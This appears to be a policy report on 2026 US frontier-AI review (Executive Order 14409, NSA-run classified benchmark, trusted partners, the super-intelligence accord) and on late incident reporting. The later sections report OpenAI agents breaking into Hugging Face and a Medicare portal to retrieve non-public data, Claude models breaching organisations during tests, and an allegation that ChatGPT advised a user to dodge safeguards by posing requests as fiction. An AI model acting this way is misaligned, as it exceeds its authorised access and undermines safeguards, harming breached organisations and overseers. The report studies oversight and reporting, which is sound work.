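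How much time the briefings gave officials is less clear. They received the warning about a week before Anthropic announced the model, perhaps earlier. But if the briefings began only after the leak, officials could have learned from the press that the model existed, though not what it could do.

### Fifty organisations, then two hundred

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including technology companies and financial firms, so that they could search their own systems for weaknesses. It called the initiative Project Glasswing and did not offer the model to the public. The Bloomberg Government editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The count is Anthropic's own, although some later articles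 repeat it as fact.

A restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start, because attackers can move faster. When a defender finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write a patch and users have to install it, which can take weeks. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it. If everyone got the model on the same day, attackers could use it to find flaws and exploit them before the patches were installed.

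Anthropic's warning reached the top of the government quickly, but CISA, the agency with the most direct use for the model, did not get access to it for about two months. CISA still had no access on April 21, although some other agencies were using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that CISA had access by June, but without White House guidance on how to use it.

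On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to about 200 organisations. A larger group can fix more software, but it also gives attackers more places to try to steal the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker get at the model. The chance that at least one does is 22% for 50 organisations and 63% for 200 (1 − 0.995^50 and 1 − 0.995^200). It therefore matters a good deal who chooses the organisations and how carefully.

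### From 90 days to 30

By the spring, the White House was considering some form of review. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, officials reportedly briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and an early draft would have made the review mandatory. The version Trump was due to sign on May 21 would have given the government access to frontier models for 90 days. He called off the signing, saying he didn't want to impede America's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. The order he signed 12 days later allowed access for up to 30 days.

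Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the shorter window as a compromise between two factions in the administration. One feared that advanced models could harm national security, and the other wanted to avoid regulating AI. Trump's stated reason for postponing the order put him closer to the second. Public accounts identify the factions only by their views, so it is unclear which officials asked for which window length.

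Each side had a reasonable case. Three months is a long time for a company to hold back a product while its rivals keep working. But 30 days is short for serious testing, and UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 took about three months. A month is probably enough to measure how well a model can hack and to warn the people who defend government networks, which is closer to the order's purpose.

NIST's role also changed. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) compared the final text with a draft that Politico had obtained. In the final text, the Commerce Secretary helps to develop the tests "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology", a phrase the draft lacked.

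### What the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is the official text of Executive Order 14409. Section 3, which deals with new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework, in consultation with NIST and the White House.

The test is a benchmark, or standard set of tasks, that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies choose a threshold, and a model that exceeds it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). This list does not include the Commerce Department, the parent of CAISI, which had tested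 models since 2024. CAISI could therefore contribute to the benchmark through Commerce but has no stated part in applying it.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that gave excellent advice on growing a dangerous virus but was poor at finding software flaws.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the company's secrets. The developer can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners", the organisations that will get the model before everyone else.

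The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe it as a period before public release, which can be much later. If Mythos Preview had gone through this process, the government could have had it in early March, a month before the first 50 organisations did, and the public would still have been waiting in June. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would comply with the order.

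Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits how agencies may read section 3, but it does not promise that the government will not block a release, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws already give agencies. Section 5 also states that the order creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company that thought officials had turned the framework into a licence could not sue under the order.

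### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Section 2 of the order directed the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives July 2 as the deadline, a month before the framework's. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

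The clearinghouse addresses a problem that models like Mythos create even when everyone using them means well. Suppose that 20 companies each scan the same free software, which two volunteers maintain. The volunteers may receive 20 reports of one flaw, several reports of flaws that don't exist and, somewhere among them, one that would let an attacker shut down a hospital. The order asks the clearinghouse to:

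1. coordinate the scanning, so that companies don't all search the same code
2. check that each reported flaw is real
3. decide which flaws need fixing first
4. help distribute the patches

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called AI systems "the most powerful tools we have ever had" for protecting networks, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center*. Of the order's provisions, the clearinghouse best fits that description. It could also do harm, because attackers would want its list of unpatched flaws. The NSA's involvement is awkward too, because an unpatched flaw can help it spy on foreign networks. The order does not specify what happens if the NSA wants a patch delayed.

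There seem to be no public figures for how many flaws the clearinghouse has handled or how quickly vendors fixed them. The White House also launched Gold Eagle, which The Next Web describes as an effort to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence and a companion to the model review.

The evidence of a change inside the government is firmer. On June 10 CISA issued a binding directive that changed how civilian agencies decide which flaws to fix first, and linked the change to the speed at which AI can find and exploit them. The directive came eight days after the executive order called for such directives, though CISA might have issued it anyway.

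### Restrictions before the framework existed

The administration began controlling releases long before the framework was ready. By June 13 Anthropic had announced that it would disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for all customers because the government had put both under export controls (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 24 that parts of the NSA, the agency that was supposed to judge such models, could no longer use Mythos 5.

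On June 26 OpenAI said it was restricting the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. Hours later Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Anthropic's shutdown lasted 19 days and OpenAI's restricted release lasted two weeks, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

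All of this happened within a month of an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. The export controls rested on existing law, so they did not contradict the order's text. But developers deciding whether to join a voluntary review had now seen what the government could do to a model that worried it.

### After the August deadline

On August 3 the White House said the agencies had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version.

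Officials presented the framework the next day to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that just because something was unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

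It is therefore hard to say which companies joined, since attending a meeting does not mean a company agreed to hand over a model. The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Google had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, but the framework did not exist then.

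The clearest case is OpenAI's Astra. In early September, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told Axios that the administration had reviewed the model. According to *ألتمان*, a report of the interview in the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan, he stressed that the process was voluntary and said OpenAI had gone through it anyway. He called the review productive, though he was about to release the model and so had a strong incentive to speak well of the reviewers.

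Neither the NSA nor any developer seems to have announced that a model crossed the classified threshold. Astra is a strong candidate, because OpenAI gave it the highest cyber capability rating on its own scale. The order provides for government access to covered models, so the government's review of Astra may mean that the NSA's director had designated it. But the government was already reviewing models before the order created that designation, so it may have reviewed Astra as part of that earlier practice.

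The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, among other things, whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This question had practical importance for UK AISI because the US government had reportedly asked American companies not to let the institute test their new models.

### The September accord and the task force

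On September 29 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four commitments for each company: internal controls to watch its models during training and use, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both.

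The accord's controls are broader than the June order's because they cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. But none of the four commitments gives the government access to a model. Companies commit to examining themselves and paying someone else to check. The vice president said at the launch that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

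Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will also consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It has 120 days to report, until about February 1, 2027. Under its charter, the group will consider whether AI developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The same article quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who complained that the group lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

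Clayton told an interviewer in October that Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He also wanted companies to speak candidly to the government. These aims conflict, as they did for the FBI's Coordinators, because people are usually less candid with the police. At its first meeting, the task force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

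On December 3, members of the force met the six companies to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are to audit against are agreed. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), and still have to develop standards for the audits themselves.

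There is no public sign that the accord or the task force replaced the June framework or took the decision about covered models away from the NSA's director. By early December, the accord and the framework both seemed to be in effect. A company could satisfy the accord without showing the government a model.

### Secret criteria

Much of the criticism has been about secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours light regulation, complained that outsiders would not know the criteria, the participating companies or the trusted partners.

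De Mooy made the most useful version of this argument because she accepted that reviewing such models before release was reasonable. She pointed out that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A developer could therefore check for itself whether its product crossed a threshold.

AI has no measure as convenient as key length. Earlier rules and bills set thresholds for the computation used to train a model, often 10^26 operations. A company can calculate that figure in advance, but better training methods can produce a more dangerous model with less computation, and later adjustments can add abilities with little extra computation. De Mooy therefore suggested using such a threshold only as a first screen, followed by tests of the model's abilities.

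There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to fail them, and a hostile government could learn what the NSA thinks AI can do. Semafor's *View* defends secrecy more broadly. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

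This is a fair reply to people who expected a safety certificate, but it doesn't explain why companies outside the August meeting should not know when the 30 days start or what happens if officials haven't finished by the end. De Mooy proposed that, if officials run out of time, the developer should be free to release the model unless the government cites a specific law and gives its reasons. Neither that rule nor annual figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended would reveal anything about hacking.

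### The choice of trusted partners

An organisation with early access to a model like Mythos can fix its systems before its competitors can fix theirs, and a security company can build products around it. The order says that partners should promote "secure innovation" and strengthen critical infrastructure, but it gives no criteria for choosing them. In August, De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and called the list industrial policy without accountability. Smaller AI companies had the same worry. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warnings that Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start.

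Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute feared that officials could use the process against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled one such company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk.

Someone has to choose who gets early access, and before the order that was Anthropic. A company will tend to think of its customers and business partners first, and CISA's absence from the early list suggests that leaving the choice to the developer alone was not ideal. The government knows better than Anthropic which small utilities would cause the most damage if they failed. The order also mentions rural hospitals and community banks, which would be unlikely to get early access on commercial grounds. Having the government and the developer choose together is better in principle, but whether it is better in practice depends on who is on the list. Publishing the number of partners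 in each industry would show this without telling attackers which organizations to target.

### Voluntary in name only

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said that a developer can decline to hand over a model but can't opt out of the NSA's label. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as saying that the agency decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) went further, arguing that the order had in effect created an involuntary licensing system and citing the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6.

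The label itself imposes no duty, so Koopman's point matters only if the label has other consequences. The June restrictions suggest that it could. But they are weaker evidence about the framework than the foundation claims, because the government used older powers against Anthropic and made a request of OpenAI, both before the framework was finished. It could have done the same if Trump had never signed the order.

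It is doubtful whether a developer can refuse the framework without consequences, although there is no public example of the government punishing one for staying out. A developer with a powerful model has to weigh 30 days of review against the risk of a longer shutdown. Most would choose the review, and it would be hard to tell afterwards whether they had joined willingly.

### An intelligence agency as judge

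Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) noted that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raised similar concerns. Officials inside the White House had also fought over who should review the most powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

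The NSA's great advantage is that its staff break into protected systems for a living, so they can judge whether a model's attack would work and whether foreign hackers could already carry it out. CAISI had a small budget and, for much of the year, no permanent director. Waiting for a civilian body to match the NSA would have meant going without a good test while the models improved.

But the NSA also stands to gain from its own judgments, because a broad definition of "covered" gives it early access to more models, which it can use to find flaws in foreign systems. Its role in developing DES, which ended up with strong S-boxes and a short key, is a reason to take both its expertise and its interests seriously.

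The government could keep using the NSA's expertise without letting the agency decide which models are covered. The NSA could run the tests and report the results to the national cyber director, who would make that decision and hear any appeal. The change would be small, because the order already requires the NSA's director to consult the national cyber director. It would separate the people who want access to the model from the person who decides whether they should be offered it, although the process would still not be public.

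## Cases from 2026 in which governments were told late or not at all

When a teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI had known for months about violent conversations on the killer's ChatGPT account and had not told the police. That September, OpenAI told the Australian government about a break-in that one of its AI agents had carried out in June. Most of the dates in both cases are public, so it is possible to work out where the delays occurred and how much a better channel would have helped.

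In Canada the danger came from a person, but in Australia a developer's own system did something nobody had told it to do. That makes the Australian case a control incident rather than a misuse incident.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then six people at the local school, and then herself. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that five of the dead were students aged 12 or 13. OpenAI's part in the story ran as follows:

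- **June 2025.** OpenAI's automated review flagged the shooter's account. Staff considered calling the police, decided not to, and banned the account.
- **After the ban.** The shooter used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her.
- **February 10, 2026.** The attack took place, at least 225 days after the ban.
- **By February 20.** OpenAI had contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the first account. It found the second only after the shooter's name became public, and reported that too.
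- **February 24.** Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa and said they were disappointed.
- **February 26.** OpenAI wrote to the ministers and promised changes.

OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged and banned the user's account and decided not to call the police. The details of the internal debate come from the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays the Journal's account that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees argued over whether to contact the police. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that some of them wanted to, but the company's leaders decided against it.

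The leaders were applying OpenAI's rule, which was to refer a user to the police only if the account showed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company found no credible or imminent planning. The rule was clear enough, but chats seldom reveal such a risk, because a person can think about an attack for months without typing a date or a place.

In a February 26 letter, OpenAI vice-president Ann O'Leary wrote that the company had made its threshold for referring accounts to police "more flexible" several months earlier, because a user might never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account under the new threshold. Global News, which quotes the letter in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, asked exactly when the change took effect and got no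 answer.

O'Leary meant this as reassurance, but if the new threshold was in place several months before her letter, it was in place before the attack. In that case, OpenAI had a rule under which it would have reported this account to the police, and evidently did not recheck the accounts it had already banned. Rechecking them would have taken fairly little work, since staff had already identified them.

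The ban itself did little to protect anyone. It removed the user from OpenAI's view for a time, and she simply opened another account.

It is less certain that a call would have prevented the attack, although British Columbia's premier, David Eby, believes it would have. The police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A report from OpenAI might have told them little new. It might also have prompted them to look again at a household that had recently had guns in it, which is the more likely way it would have helped.

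Reporters have since published claims about what the conversations contained. In September the magazine Mother Jones alleged that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting her requests as fiction. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the federal government thought the article raised "serious questions". On November 24, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relayed a later media allegation that ChatGPT had also given advice on 3D-printed weapons accessories. If the allegations are true, practical questions about weapons on the shooter's first account would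 make the decision of June 2025 much harder to defend, while such questions on her second account would mean that OpenAI had failed to notice a banned user.

OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police was wrong, and it stemmed from some reluctance to involve them at all. OpenAI had no trouble finding the RCMP after the attack, so the lack of a contact was not the main fault. Late detection was not the main fault either, at least for the first account. A named officer would have been useful in June 2025 only if OpenAI's staff had been allowed to call about a case they were unsure of.

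OpenAI promised in February to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, at the ministers' request. There is no public confirmation that it has done so. British Columbia sued the company in California in September over the failure to warn. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes the province's claim that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised. That is one side's case, but OpenAI could easily answer this part by naming the police forces it now deals with.

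### Calling the police on weak evidence

OpenAI defended its high threshold by telling CityNews, for *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), that police arriving unannounced at someone's home can be distressing and that reporting users raises privacy concerns. The company has an interest in this argument, because customers may leave a service that reports them, but the argument is serious regardless of OpenAI's motives.

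Most people who write about violence to a chatbot will not hurt anybody. Some are writing novels, and others are angry or ill. Suppose, for illustration, that staff review 10,000 accounts in a year for violent content and that five belong to people who will attack someone. With a strict threshold, staff might refer 20 accounts to the police, including one of the five. With a looser threshold, they might refer 500, including three. They would identify two more attackers but also report another 478 people who would have done nothing.

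The visit could be dangerous as well as upsetting for some of those people, particularly if they are in a mental health crisis when armed officers arrive. Others who hear about such visits may stop confiding in anyone. A person who has done nothing wrong may stay in a police file for years.

How bad this tradeoff is depends on what the police do with a name. Before visiting anyone, they can check their own records, which can make weak evidence much stronger. In the example above, a flagged user has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an attacker. If the police have previously removed guns from attackers' homes 100 times as often as from other flagged users' homes, a record of such a removal raises that chance to about 1 in 21. That is enough to justify a careful conversation, but hardly an arrest.

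OpenAI could not have made this check because it didn't know about the removed firearms, and the police didn't know about the chats. This gap is the strongest argument for a standing contact between a developer and the police. Such a contact would need its own limits. The police could agree to delete any name that matches nothing in their records, and the company could send a short description first and the full conversation only if an officer finds a reason to ask for it. Even with these limits, the police would be checking hundreds of innocent people against their files.

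Eby wants a national minimum threshold that applies to every company, because he thinks companies "cannot be trusted to set their own". He has a point, since OpenAI changed its threshold without telling the public and still won't say when it did so. But a legal threshold could lead companies to report too many people. If a company is penalised for each attacker it fails to report but not for reporting innocent users, its lawyers will tell it to report nearly everyone. The police would then have thousands of names and little idea which to look at first. Canada's privacy law does not require companies to pass on troubling behaviour. In February the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, mentioned plans to update that law but gave no date.

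### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI asked an unreleased agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data.

Documents tabled in parliament on November 23 give most of the dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives them in Australian eastern time, so it dates the breach to June 19, while reports that use the American date put it on June 18.

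| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves non-public files | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11, 2.12pm | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
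| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber officials know by about this date | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

Late detection accounted for 54 of the 92 days it took for news of the breach to reach senior officials. OpenAI then spent at least 29 days deciding what to say, and the Australian government took nine more to pass the news upwards. Services Australia did not know about the breach until it read the email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the agency might never have discovered it by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

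OpenAI's 29-day delay is the hardest to excuse. Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The delay did allow OpenAI to report that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, but it could have sent a two-line warning in August and that reassurance in September. CISA's playbook had encouraged companies to report in that order since January 2025.

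OpenAI also chose a poor route by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. The email sat there for almost 36 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said his colleagues had seen a technical problem and looked for technical people. He conceded that they should have gone to ministers as well.

OpenAI had an earlier opportunity to tell the government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman early in September, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI had known about the breach for about three weeks by then, though it is unclear whether Altman himself knew. The company had access to the deputy prime minister and a low-level contact address, but it seems to have lacked a contact in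 between, such as an official who handles cyber incidents every day and can wake a minister if necessary.

The Australian side was slow too. Services Australia reasonably took until September 15 to confirm the weakness, but by then nobody had told Australia's AI Safety Institute or its National Cyber Security Coordinator, although someone could have called them both on the first afternoon. The tabled messages also show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. If the two sides had already been working together, they could have settled this by phone.

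Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach during a visit to the United Nations and complained to Altman about the delay (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). He said no personal information was believed to be affected (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and later called the incident minor in terms of privacy. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents reached data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

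Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify victims even when it did not fully understand what had happened. He said it had also begun monitoring models in real time during training and testing, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. As an example of faster notification, he said OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another breach the previous week within 48 hours. That is a large improvement on 83 days, and the FBI's claims of rapid reporting by biologists lack dated evidence of this kind. However, it is a single case, and OpenAI handled it under national scrutiny.

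### Hugging Face and the three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI might not have found the Medicare breach without an earlier intrusion by its agents. From July 11 to 13, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. It then searched its past training and testing for similar events, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that this search found the Australian breaches.

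In this case the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion first. A government agency could have learned of it from Hugging Face's statement three days after it ended, but OpenAI could not have told the agency whose agents were involved until July 20, because it had not yet worked that out. The developer's detection was therefore late again, though by days rather than weeks.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Some of these breaches may have gone unreported for more than three months. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for cases like the Australian ones. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney inquiry that it had found none.

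No clear public record seems to exist of which authorities OpenAI and Anthropic told about the breaches disclosed in July, or when. Both companies may have called the FBI within hours, or officials may have learned of the breaches from the news. Without the dates, outsiders cannot tell whether the channels described in earlier sections worked in their first real tests. The companies could settle this by publishing when each breach happened, when they learned of it and when they told an agency.

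The searches appear to have uncovered many incidents. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on having AI models search about 50 petabytes of records, and was looking back as far as November 2025.

### Where the two kinds of case differ

The privacy argument for a high reporting threshold in the Tumbler Ridge case barely applies when a developer's own agent breaks into a system. In the Medicare case, the agent was doing OpenAI's own work, so OpenAI had no customer to protect and the confidential information at stake was its own. The victim had a right to know. A false alarm would have taken up an hour of a security team's time, whereas a false report about a user could send police to a teenager's home. A developer should therefore report its own agents' actions even on quite weak evidence,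 but require stronger evidence before reporting what its users say.

The two cases also require contacting different organizations. A police force can check a person against its records but can't do much about an AI agent that has already finished its task. The operator of a breached system needs the technical details, and the national cyber agency needs to know whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. In Australia the police played almost no part, telling the inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

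In both cases, OpenAI waited for a degree of certainty that it could not easily reach alone, while the other side held information that would have helped. A search of old records after the Hugging Face intrusion found the Medicare breach, and a similar search of banned accounts after OpenAI loosened its threshold could have found the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

### Would a legal duty have been faster?

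Australia ordered a review on the day the Medicare breach became public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* called for advice on reporting thresholds and pathways and on what AI companies should have to tell the government. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the findings behind them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties.

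Australia has no reporting duty yet. The third recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation has no start date. Legislation is due in 2027. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome a duty to report because that would make expectations clear.

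The Medicare dates show roughly how much a reporting deadline could help. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have heard by about August 15, day 57, instead of day 83. That would have saved 26 days, but not the first 54, which passed before OpenAI discovered what had happened. A deadline alone would even give a careless developer a slight reason not to look for problems. The obligations the government is considering include maintaining security controls throughout development and deployment. If that includes monitoring agents while they work, it could save more time than the deadline.

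The review also asked officials to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. This may make companies less candid, because a company that promptly reports a breach might be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. Apparently to address this problem, the review proposed protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing rules that limit how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. Whether companies report early will depend heavily on how those protections are written.

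British MPs reached a similar view on November 18, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the regulation of AI. The Australian proposals, however, are mainly about what AI systems do, so they probably would not cover a case like Tumbler Ridge, in which the model's maker had a warning about one of its users.

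## How frontier AI developers differ from earlier research communities

Frontier AI developers are large companies that keep their best work private and earn billions from it, whereas cryptographers and biologists mostly published their findings and few had anything to sell. The closest match in the earlier cases is IBM, which needed the government's permission to export its cipher.

| | Cryptography in the 1970s | Biology from the 2000s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
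|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the knowledge | IBM and some university researchers | University and company laboratories, DNA sellers, a few amateurs | A few large companies |
| How many parties | One main company and a few dozen academics | Tens of thousands of researchers | Five developers with US testing agreements |
| How open the work was | Academics published; IBM kept its design rules secret | Researchers published most results and methods | Companies keep their best models and many test results private |
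| What they stood to lose | Papers, grants and, for IBM, export sales | Papers, grants and, for DNA sellers, orders | Revenue, trade secrets and government contracts |

The five developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### Five relationships instead of thousands

A security agency can get to know the five frontier AI developers well, since one official could call all of them in an afternoon. UK AISI met OpenAI about once a week for part of 2025. By contrast, the FBI met only a small share of the country's biologists, even with a Coordinator in every field office.

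The number of frontier AI companies is unlikely to grow quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the cost of leading-edge AI multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models. Few newcomers can compete under those conditions. But any of the leading companies could overtake the others, so an agency can't rely on knowing only the one that is ahead this year.

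The drawback is that each relationship matters more. When a biologist wouldn't talk to the FBI, the bureau lost one source among thousands. If one of five developers stops talking to an agency, the agency loses information about a fifth of the companies, and perhaps about the model it most needs to understand.

Concentration also makes the companies more vulnerable to government action than a branch of biology, which no official could have shut down with a single letter. The export controls that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 were a directive to Anthropic alone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. It couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so everybody lost access, including businesses and government users in allied countries.

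### How long a head start lasts

Early access to a closed model is useful only until people can get something similar elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. On that estimate, an agency that sees a closed model 30 days before its first outside users has about four months before a comparable model is available to everyone, including people the agency doesn't want to have it.

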